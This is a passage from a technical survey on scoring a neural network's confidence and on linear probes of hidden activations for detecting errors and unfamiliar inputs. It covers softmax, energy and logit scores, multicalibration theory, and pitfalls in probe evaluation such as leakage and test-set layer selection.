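Temperature scaling cannot change how answers rank by confidence when a language model gives only one confidence number *s* for each answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats *s* and 1 − *s* as the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The rescaled confidence at temperature *T* is then σ(ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/*T*), which rises whenever *s* rises. In the paper's test, scaling left the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

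Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, instead used temperature to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They tried temperatures up to 1,000 for their detector, ODIN, and chose the one that separated the images best. At a temperature of 1,000, each of the *K* labels receives a probability close to 1/*K*. These values are useless as probabilities, but their tiny differences still rank the inputs. For a large temperature *T*, MSP is approximately (1/*K*)(1 + (*z*_max − *z*_mean)/*T*), so the ranking depends on how far the top logit lies above the average logit. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies found that ODIN succeeds mainly because its ranking relies on logits rather than probabilities.

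ODIN also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises MSP, which tends to raise it more for images like those in the training data. This takes a gradient calculation and a second run through the network, so ODIN needs more computation than a score read directly from the output. With one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised the AUROC for detecting crops from Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, from 95.3% to 99.1%. With a version of the network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN raised it from 83.0% to 97.1%.

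Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the pixel changes separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. Still, ODIN had an advantage in the comparison because MSP was not tuned on any unfamiliar images.

### The constant that softmax discards

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a top probability of 0.88, but their energies are −2.13 and −12.13. Raising the temperature does not recover the constant, because at high temperatures the softmax score depends approximately on *z*_max − *z*_mean, where the constant also cancels. Of these scores, only the maximum logit and the energy score retain it.

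Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this constant helps to identify unfamiliar inputs. They show that

ln MSP = energy + maximum logit.

The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the maximum logit plus the energy, which is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energies are much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

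Liu and colleagues also argue that training by log loss lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Training does raise the true label's logit, but it also lowers the others. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not directly favor any particular energy. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether familiar inputs end up with lower energy.

Their results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the metric. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, energy reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six datasets. Mean AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. AUROC fell on two of the datasets, including the house-number collection from the example above, where it dropped from 91.9% to 91.0%.

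*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that the maximum logit improves most on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when a classifier has many similar labels. For example, a familiar dog that could belong to either of two breeds might have logits of (10, 10, 0), and an unfamiliar object might have (3, 0, 0). The dog's MSP is 0.50 and the object's is 0.91, so MSP wrongly ranks the dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The maximum logit is 10 for the dog and 3 for the object, which ranks them correctly.

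Using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) raised the mean AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 85.2% to 87.2% with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and from 76.0% to 85.8% with the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the gain was 0.14 percentage points. On ImageNet, however, the maximum logit did worse than MSP at detecting one kind of random noise, with an AUROC of 79% against 89%.

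These gains are in OOD detection and may not carry over to error detection. For the familiar dog, the classifier has about an even chance of naming the wrong breed, but a maximum logit of 10 makes its answer look reliable.

### Scores for whole answers

A language model produces a probability distribution over its vocabulary at every token, so an answer of *n* tokens has *n* distributions to summarise. Let *q*ₜ be the probability the model gave to the token it produced at position *t*, and *H*ₜ the entropy of the full distribution at that position. The first column of values below is for an invented four-token answer with probabilities 0.95, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.98 and entropies 0.2, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.1. The last column is for the same answer followed by six routine tokens, each with probability 0.99 and entropy 0.1.

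| Score | Formula | Four tokens | Ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | (1/*n*) Σ ln *q*ₜ | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Perplexity | exp(−mean log-probability) | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| Mean entropy | (1/*n*) Σ *H*ₜ | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Peak entropy | largest *H*ₜ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Mean log-probability and perplexity rank answers in the same order of confidence, since one is a decreasing function of the other. If an answer contains an uncertain date, surrounding it with standard phrasing makes the answer look safer by both measures, and by mean entropy, without making the date more reliable. Peak entropy does not change when such phrasing is added. But a long answer has more opportunities for a high peak, and the peak may occur where several wordings are equally good.

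None of these scores measures directly whether an answer is true. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish the calibration of next-token probabilities from calibration on question answering. They cite earlier work that found language models fairly well calibrated in both senses after pretraining, and found that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning can undo this. Users also change the temperature to make text more or less varied, which changes every probability, so scores from different answers are comparable only if they were computed at the same temperature.

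Researchers also have to decide which output symbols to include in the softmax. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a speech recogniser that assigned high probability to a "blank" symbol at most time steps, whether the audio was normal or distorted. They removed the blank's logit before applying softmax because the remaining probabilities better distinguished normal from distorted audio. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can apply softmax to only a language model's logits for the answer letters, then use the same scores as for ordinary classifiers.

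### The fitted output baseline

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no labelled errors, while a probe may be trained on thousands of them. If a probe performs better than MSP, it may be because of these labels rather than the activations.

In a second experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a decoder to a speech classifier to reconstruct the input from the hidden layers, then trained a small scoring network to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones. On recordings with real background noise and on Chinese speech, this network had a mean AUROC of 97%, against 80% for the softmax score. The noise had barely affected the classifier, whose error rate was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech, so the softmax score had little to detect. The result suggests that hidden layers can reveal unfamiliar inputs that the output does not. But the scoring network was trained on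 examples with other kinds of noise, while the softmax score used no such examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the hidden layers.

A fitted output baseline makes the comparison between probes and softmax confidence fairer. This baseline is a classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on the same examples and labels as the probe but given only the network's outputs, such as logits or probabilities. It can learn, for example, that the network's "dog" answers are wrong more often than its "ship" answers at the same maximum softmax probability (MSP).

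*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that logits other than the largest help detect unfamiliar inputs. The method combines the maximum logit with other high-ranking logits selected for each model. On ImageNet, with 95% of familiar images accepted, the share of unfamiliar images accepted was 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone.

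A baseline that uses every logit can overfit. Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling, which Mattei and Loureiro describe as equivalent to logistic regression on the logits. With 100 labels, it has 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 validation images. On a CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%, while matrix scaling raised it to 25.49%. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later work found that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if it is carefully regularised, which means penalising large or unnecessary weights. A fitted output baseline needs the same care, since overfitting it would exaggerate the probe's advantage.

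### What each step can lose

Each step from the last hidden activation to the logits, then the probabilities, then a single score can discard information about whether the answer is wrong. A probe can only use information in the hidden activations that the later layers or the summary score dropped.

The last layer usually computes *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the last hidden activation, *W* a matrix of weights and *b* a list of offsets. If there are fewer labels than hidden dimensions, some changes to *h* have no effect on any logit. In the MNIST classifier, *h* has 256 entries and there are ten logits, so *h* can move in at least 246 independent directions without changing the output. One of these directions might reflect how blurred an image is, in which case a probe could use it to predict errors but MSP could not. However, training does not reward storing useful information in those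 directions, because the loss does not depend on them.

A language model usually has more logits than hidden dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 768 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its logits give 50,257 linear equations in 768 unknowns. Unless the weight matrix is degenerate, anyone with the weights and the full logits could solve for the last activation, taken after the final normalisation step. Softmax discards any constant added to every logit, which removes at most one of the 768 dimensions.

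A linear probe on that normalised activation is therefore equivalent to a linear function of the full logits. If the probe outperforms entropy, the logits also contained the useful information, but reducing them to one number lost it. The probe may still be easier to train than one on the logits, since it has 768 weights instead of 50,257. Some services also reveal only the probabilities of a few top tokens, not the full logits. To find information that the logits lack, a probe generally has to use earlier layers or the overall scale of the activation, which normalisation removes.

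### Entropy as a loss forecast

Entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, is the average log loss a model would have if its probabilities were accurate, since label *i* would then appear with probability *p*ᵢ and cause a loss of −ln *p*ᵢ. A probe can predict the loss better than entropy does only if it identifies inputs on which those probabilities are systematically wrong.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and gives the output (0.8, 0.2) to every photograph in two equally large groups. It labels them all "cat" and is right for 95% of the first group and 65% of the second.

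| Group | Output | Accuracy | Entropy | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.8, 0.2) | 95% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Second | (0.8, 0.2) | 65% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Entropy is the same for every photograph, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.50. A probe that could identify the group from the activations would rank photographs in the second group as more likely to be errors. With 100 photographs in each group, there are 40 errors and 160 right answers, giving 6,400 pairs of one error and one right answer. The error ranks higher in 3,325 pairs, and another 2,750 are ties, each counted as half. The probe's AUROC is therefore 4,700/6,400, or 0.73.

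Temperature scaling would not help, because the overconfidence in one group offsets the underconfidence in the other. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best-fitting temperature, a model's average entropy equals its average log loss on the data used for fitting. Here both averages are already 0.50, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the output unchanged.

A fitted output baseline would also have an AUROC of 0.50, since the two groups have identical outputs. The probe's whole advantage of 0.23 would be incremental gain. If the second group instead receives (0.2, 0.8) and the answer "dog" is right 65% of the time, MSP still has an AUROC of 0.50 and the probe still reaches 0.73. But the fitted output baseline can now score "dog" answers as less reliable, so it also reaches 0.73 and the probe adds nothing.

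### Loss prediction and multicalibration

Gollakota and colleagues use multicalibration to make this argument precise. A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities are accurate on average within many overlapping groups of inputs, as well as overall.

They consider two labels, *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and a model that gives label 1 the probability *p*. The loss ℓ must lie between 0 and 1 and be proper, which means that reporting the true probability minimises its average. One example is squared loss, (*y* − *p*)². For each such loss, *H*(*p*) is the average loss if *p* is accurate, and for squared loss it equals *p*(1 − *p*). A loss predictor *f* estimates the loss from a set of features, which can include hidden activations. Its advantage is the reduction in mean squared error relative to *H*:

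adv(*f*) = E[(ℓ − *H*)²] − E[(ℓ − *f*)²]

The multicalibration error (MCE) measures how strongly the model's residual *y* − *p* varies with some function *c* of the same features, where *c* comes from a chosen class *C*:

MCE(*C*, *p*) = max |E[(*y* − *p*) · *c*]|

For any class *F* of loss predictors, their main theorem states that

½ · max adv(*f*) over *F* ≤ MCE(*C*, *p*) ≤ √(max adv(*f*) over *F*′).

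Here *C* contains the function (*f* − *H*) · *H*′(*p*) for each *f* in *F*, where *H*′ is the slope of *H*. The larger class *F*′ also contains weighted combinations of each *f* with *H*. The left side means that if a predictor has an advantage of *a*, the multicalibration error is at least *a*/2. The right side means that if the error is α, someone can build a predictor with an advantage of at least α².

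The cat and dog example satisfies these bounds under squared loss with "cat" as label 1. Both groups have *H* = 0.16, but their true average losses are 0.07 and 0.25. A predictor that outputs those two averages has an advantage of 0.0081. The matching multicalibration error is also 0.0081, which lies between the bounds of about 0.004 and 0.09.

The same theorem covers output-based detectors. If the only feature is the model's output, an advantage means the model has ordinary miscalibration, which a developer could correct by adjusting the probabilities. If the features include activations, the miscalibration can be in groups of inputs that the output does not distinguish. Log loss can exceed 1, so the theorem applies to it only if the probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

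At *p* = 0.5, no loss predictor can improve on *H*, however inaccurate the probability is, because both labels give the same loss (0.69 for log loss). Near this point, only a small improvement is possible. At an output of (0.51, 0.49), for example, the log loss is 0.67 for a right answer and 0.71 for a wrong one. A probe trained to predict log loss therefore gains little from distinguishing these cases, whereas a probe trained on error labels gains more.

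Gollakota and colleagues extend the theorem to losses that depend only on the final answer, including error. This version applies only when no blanket change, such as answering "dog" whenever the classifier would say "cat", could reduce the loss. Rabanser and Papernot use the result for error to argue that a selective classifier's distance from a perfect ranking depends on how well a loss predictor can forecast the classifier's mistakes.

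A detector that predicts a model's loss more accurately does not necessarily rank inputs better. For example, if a model gives every answer a probability of 0.99 and is right 80% of the time, a constant prediction can estimate its loss much better than entropy does, but both have an AUROC of 0.50. If MSP equals the true chance of a right answer for every possible activation, no detector that uses only those activations can have a higher AUROC than MSP, because ranking inputs by their true risk of error maximises AUROC.

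Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between loss prediction and calibration error on two datasets of bank customers, one about credit defaults and one about marketing. They trained six kinds of model, then fitted loss predictors to the input features and each model's output. The predictors' advantage was larger for models with higher calibration error in their worst subgroup. For models that were well calibrated overall, including small neural networks, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. The experiments support the theorem, but they do not show how much miscalibration a probe could find in a large network, because the loss predictors did not use hidden activations.

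## Training a linear probe on frozen activations

A linear probe is a single logistic or ridge regression on stored activations, so it is quick to fit. Its AUROC depends much more on the choice of labels, inputs and layer than on the fitting, and careless choices can make a probe look far better than it is.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a typical recipe to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small language model, would solve 444 programming tasks:

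1. Run the frozen model on each prompt and store the hidden activation at the last prompt token, a vector of 2,560 numbers per layer.
2. Let the model write one program per task, run the task's tests on it, and label the task as passed or failed.
3. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks for testing.
4. Using only the other 80%, standardise the activations and compress them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
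5. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty by cross-validation within the same 80%, then fit a logistic regression.
6. Score the held-out tasks and calculate the AUROC.

Over 50 random splits the mean AUROC was 0.881, from activations that the model computed before it had written any code.

### Standardising and fitting

Standardising an activation *h* means subtracting the training mean *μ* from each entry and dividing by the training standard deviation *s*, which gives *x* = (*h* − *μ*)/*s*. Without this step, the penalty described below would favor dimensions that happen to have large values. The probe estimates the probability of an error as *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*). Fitting chooses the *w* and *b* that minimise

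−Σ (*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model got training input *i* wrong and 0 if it got it right. The sum is the probe's own log loss, not the frozen model's. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of *w*, so the probe uses large weights only where they improve the fit enough to pay for themselves. Many papers report *C* = 1/λ instead of λ, so a small *C* means a strong penalty.

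If the target is the model's log loss ℓ, ridge regression takes the place of logistic regression. It minimises

Σ (ℓᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

and has an exact solution. If *X* holds one standardised training input per row, ℓ̄ is the mean training loss and *I* is the identity matrix, then *b* = ℓ̄ and

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ(ℓ − ℓ̄).

Suppose the activation has one dimension, with values −1, −1, 1 and 1 for four training inputs whose losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.9. The mean loss is 0.7. With no penalty, *w* is 2/4 = 0.5, so the probe predicts a loss of 1.2 at *x* = 1. With λ = 4, *w* is 2/8 = 0.25 and the prediction is 0.95. The ranking of inputs is the same in both cases, but with many dimensions the penalty can change it, because it shrinks the weights most along directions in which the activations vary little.

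Ridge regression minimizes squared errors, so the input with a loss of 1.9 pulls the fit upwards more than the other three. A researcher who needs only a ranking can fit the logarithm of the loss instead, which reduces the influence of such extreme values.

### Choosing the target

The same activations can serve several targets, and each target leads the probe to pick up something different.

| Target | Label for each input | What the probe learns to find |
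|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 if the answer is wrong | Answers likely to be wrong, whatever probability the model gave them |
| High loss | 1 if the log loss exceeds a cut-off | Inputs whose correct label got little probability, including some the model got right |
| Loss | The log loss itself | The expected size of the loss, with most influence from extreme cases |
| Distribution | 1 if the input comes from another source | Any difference between the two sources, including irrelevant ones such as image format |

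With a loss cut-off of 0.9, the high-loss label is the opposite of the error label for both of the earlier photographs, the half-hidden dog and the floppy-eared cat.

The cut-off also sets the base rate of high-loss tokens. Suppose a language model's losses on ten tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4, 2.2 and 4.0. A cut-off of 0.5 labels five of them high-loss, a cut-off of 1 labels three, and a cut-off of 3 labels one. With a fixed cut-off, the same loss counts as high for every model, but the base rate drops as models improve. A percentile cut-off, such as the worst tenth, keeps the base rate steady, but it may correspond to a loss of 3 for one model and 0.5 for another. In either case, the researcher should set the cut-off on the probe's training data.

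A probe can accurately detect a condition that resembles failure and still not predict failure. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested this on multi-step arithmetic problems by replacing one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one. Probes trained to recognise the tampered problems had AUROCs above 0.98 on all five models tested. When the same probes were used to predict which tampered problems would end in a wrong final answer, their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53. The researchers did not retrain the probes to predict wrong final answers, so the activations may still have held the information needed to do so.

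A probe trained on error labels can also learn information that is already in the classifier's output. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) trained a small neural network on a classifier's hidden layer to predict whether the classifier's answers were correct. When the small network predicted a correct answer, the classifier's softmax output had a higher maximum probability and lower entropy than when it predicted an error, so the small network had at least partly relearned the classifier's confidence.

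The labels used to train a probe can be wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels marked some correct answers as incorrect, along with every answer the grading software could not parse. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict odd formatting as well as faulty reasoning.

### Inputs that neither the model nor the test has used

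A model makes few errors on its training data. An image network that classifies 99.9% of 50,000 training images correctly gives a probe only 50 errors to learn from, and many of those may be mislabelled images. The network is also unusually confident on images it has trained on, so its activations on them are a poor guide to its activations on new images. If the network is 95% accurate on 10,000 new images, those images give the probe 500 errors.

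The probe therefore needs labelled data that the model did not train on, and the test needs data that neither the model nor the probe has used. If the researcher uses 60% of the new images to fit the probe, 20% to choose its settings and 20% to test it, the test set has only about 100 errors for estimating the AUROC. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently because each input is used for testing once.

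Someone reusing an old probe can easily test it on its own training data by accident. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares how well two probes find the step where a solution goes wrong. In the pooled evaluation, about two thirds of the cases came from solutions used to train one of the probes, and that probe scored higher. The paper therefore also evaluates both probes on problems that were not in that probe's training data, which leaves 205 to 242 cases per run.

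### Which token and which layer

A language model computes a separate vector for every token at every layer, so the researcher has to pick a token or combine several. A probe on the last prompt token can use information from the whole prompt and give a warning before the model answers. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses the last token of the model's completed tool call, which is a request to another program. For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues used the answer letter's token. When their models had to produce the codes of security weaknesses, they averaged the activations over the tokens of those codes. Researchers can also average over the whole text, but this includes early tokens, whose activations don't reflect the text that follows them.

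In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probes on the last token and on the average over all tokens had AUROCs within 0.005 of each other on every model. At the embedding layer, the last-token probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, because that layer represents each token without its context and the last token was the same in tampered and untampered problems. The probe could detect tampering only after later layers had brought in information from earlier tokens.

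Probes usually work best on a broad band of layers in the middle or later part of a language model. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested every layer of three models on true and false answers from existing benchmarks. On natural-language questions, the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen. Using one fixed layer per model would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 on any dataset. Di Cicco tested only the top eight of 36 layers, and the cross-validated AUROC for each was between 0.873 and 0.878. Performance declined slightly towards the last layer, whereas Alain and Bengio found that it improved steadily with depth in image networks. Di Cicco suggests that a language model's last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

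### Choosing the layer without the test set

Many papers fit a probe at every layer and report the highest test AUROC. This inflates the result even if all the layers are equally good. If 30 layers each had a true AUROC of 0.80, and their test estimates had independent sampling errors with a standard deviation of about 0.02, the highest estimate would average about 0.84. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so their sampling errors are correlated and the real inflation is smaller.

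In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied networks that analyse recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They found that choosing the layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the best layer outperformed the output layer. A paper that chooses layers by test score will always appear to find that the best layer matches or beats the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates.

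Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by using two loops. The outer loop sets aside a test portion, and the inner loop divides the remaining data into, say, five parts. The inner loop fits every combination of layer and penalty on four parts and scores it on the fifth, rotating through all five. The researcher then refits the best combination on all the non-test data and scores the test portion once. Di Cicco did this for each of the 50 splits. The inner loop selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, so the 0.881 describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer. The reported interval of ±0.008 covers variation between splits of the same 444 tasks, so it is too narrow as a guide to performance on new tasks.

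*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that choosing settings does not inflate its results. Standard cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation on one model and 0.026 lower on another, and both differences were smaller than the variation between folds. But the standard version always compressed the activations to eight dimensions instead of choosing the number that scored best on the test data, so the comparison does not measure how much selecting on the test data would have raised the AUROC.

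There are simpler ways to keep the test set out of the choice:

- Li and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at 70% of the model's depth.
- *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training set.
- *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) ranks the layers by cross-validation on the training set, then averages the predictions of separate probes on the best few. (Some image detectors instead pass the outputs of several probes to a second classifier.)

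### Shared questions and other shortcuts

Splitting answers at random can put the same question in both the training and test sets. If a model answers each question five times, a probe may learn to recognise the questions the model usually gets wrong, which would inflate its test AUROC. Maths problems generated from one template with different numbers can inflate AUROC in the same way. Splitting by question or template, including in any inner cross-validation loop, avoids this by keeping related records in the same set.

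Leakage does not always affect the results. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* repeated its evaluation with all versions of a problem in the same fold, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.003. Leakage is a greater concern for Aiersilan's set of invented true and false statements. Its 400 items draw on only 78 facts, such as capital cities and chemical symbols, so the same facts must recur. Aiersilan balanced the split by class, which does not keep a fact's statements together. The probes' AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on this set could therefore come partly from facts that also appeared in the training data.

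A probe can also rely on a simple property of the input, such as its length. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone predicted whether the program would pass, with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove this effect, Di Cicco used linear regression on the training tasks to predict each activation dimension from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of its success did not depend linearly on length. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, by contrast, a rule based only on length beat both probes in all 20 pooled runs. Both findings required a length baseline, which takes minutes to fit.

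### How many labels a probe needs

Di Cicco trained probes on about 355 tasks with 2,560 dimensions each. When there are more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so a perfect training score is meaningless. The AUROC on held-out tasks is still a fair estimate of the probe's performance, but the probe may be worse than it would be with more data, because many weight vectors fit the training set equally well and most of them generalize poorly. The L2 penalty favors smaller weight vectors. Di Cicco most often chose the strongest penalty available, *C* = 0.001, which *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also uses.

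*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a pilot study to estimate how many examples are needed to compare two probes. The researcher runs both probes on a small dataset, takes half the difference between their scores as a margin, and uses a theoretical bound to find how many examples would keep each score within that margin of the best achievable. The paper calculates that a margin of 0.05 with 4,096 dimensions needs about 40,000 examples. The calculation appears to be wrong because it counts 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, while 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each allow (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. With the larger count, the same formula gives about 73 million examples. The advice to run a pilot is sound, but bounds of this kind assume the worst case and are too loose for planning an experiment.

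Experiments suggest that far fewer labels can be enough. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on between 32 and a million labels and found that their error falls predictably towards a floor as the number of labels grows. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a simple probe on the last token, with 3,584 weights, approached its floor with fewer labels than a more elaborate probe with 100,352 weights.

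Errors may be scarce even in a large dataset. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and tried adding artificial ones written by another language model. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the other model's writing style. The method suits targets such as spam better than error detection, because the artificial errors would come from the other model rather than the frozen one.

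### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the activations and how much from the probe's ability to memorise. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, and then trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which every distinct word had a fixed random label. The control labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

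| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The language model's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

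Critics dispute what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it is unlike a real language task, because the ideal solution memorises the training words' labels and guesses the most common label for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when probes used a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and how easily each word can be identified from the activations.

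Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is unclear how to extend the random-label control beyond single words. Words recur in the training and test sets, so a probe can memorise their random labels and reuse them at test time. In error detection, if every question appears only once, random labels give a held-out AUROC of about 0.5 however large the probe is, so the control no longer tests how much the probe can memorise. An AUROC well above 0.5 would indicate leakage, but one near 0.5 does not rule out every shortcut.

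The control is more useful when the random labels follow a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls on probes that separate successful from failed hidden states, where the success rate depends on the state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests whether the probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps each position's success rate but leaves nothing else to learn. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they had learned more than position. The same approach works for question topic, template or prompt length.

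Another useful control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Jeon and colleagues found that, for half of their models, untrained networks matched or beat trained ones on sleep and emotion tasks. If an error probe did as well on the untrained copy, it would be detecting difficult inputs from their surface features and would not need anything the model had learned.

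### Linear and non-linear probes

Belinkov describes two opposing views of how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes because they have to rely on information the network has already made accessible. Others argue for the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. For a detector, the better probe is the one that ranks new inputs better, provided the test is free of leakage.

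Non-linear probes have not shown a consistent advantage over linear ones. Aiersilan compared linear probes with networks with two hidden layers, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of probe on the activations of one Qwen model. On 1,750 multiple-choice questions, logistic regression with an L2 penalty had an AUROC of 0.829, against 0.809 for boosted decision trees and 0.783 for a neural network. On 8,664 answers containing security codes, the trees did best, with 0.959 against 0.948 for logistic regression and 0.933 for the neural network. More flexible probes need more data to fit well, which may explain why they did worse than logistic regression on the smaller set.

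A non-linear probe is still worth trying when the warning sign is non-linear, such as distance from a decision boundary. Hewitt and Liang found that fewer hidden units and an L2 penalty can make non-linear probes more selective, but that dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably do so.

### Running cost

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the model's existing output. A linear probe adds one multiplication per dimension. For a language model with 7 billion parameters and 3,584 dimensions per layer, this is about one two-millionth of the work of producing a single token. Preparing the probe takes more resources. Storing one vector of 16-bit values per layer for each of 10,000 inputs to a 28-layer model takes about 2 gigabytes, and storing vectors for every token of 500-token texts would take about a terabyte. Someone also has to label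 the answers, and anyone running the probe needs access to the model's activations, which many commercial services do not provide.

Sampling-based detectors have the model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. They need no labels, but they multiply the computation needed for each answer. Aiersilan's versions generated five or ten extra answers per question and reached an AUROC of at most 0.541, while the probes needed a single pass through the model. The comparison is unfair to sampling, as Aiersilan acknowledges, because the answers being judged came from the benchmarks, and disagreement among the model's own answers reveals little about whether those are true.

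In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), a probe on a language model's activations predicted the next value in a series about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 forecasts sampled from the model. This suggests how much sampling a probe might avoid, though the paper studied forecasting rather than error detection.

Probing a shallower layer saves computation only if the model can stop there. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) uses a model's hidden layers to screen prompts for hidden malicious instructions. To shorten the delay for each prompt, it takes a shallower layer if that layer's accuracy on training data is within 0.5 percentage points of the best. If the probed model is going to answer the prompt anyway, an early layer saves computation only when the probe's warning stops the model before it writes the answer.

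## Image classifiers: probes against softmax confidence

For well-trained classifiers on ordinary photographs, hidden activations have usually added little to softmax confidence. They have helped much more when the network had been trained on wrong labels, when the images were altered or unfamiliar, or when the network's confidence was unreliable. Two early studies, from 2018 and 2020, show most of this pattern.

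### Class probes at every layer

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, built an error detector for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They froze the network and fitted a linear probe at each of 17 levels, the last being the network's output. Each probe predicted which of the ten classes a photograph belonged to. A separate classifier took all the probes' outputs, 170 numbers per photograph, and predicted whether the network's own answer was right.

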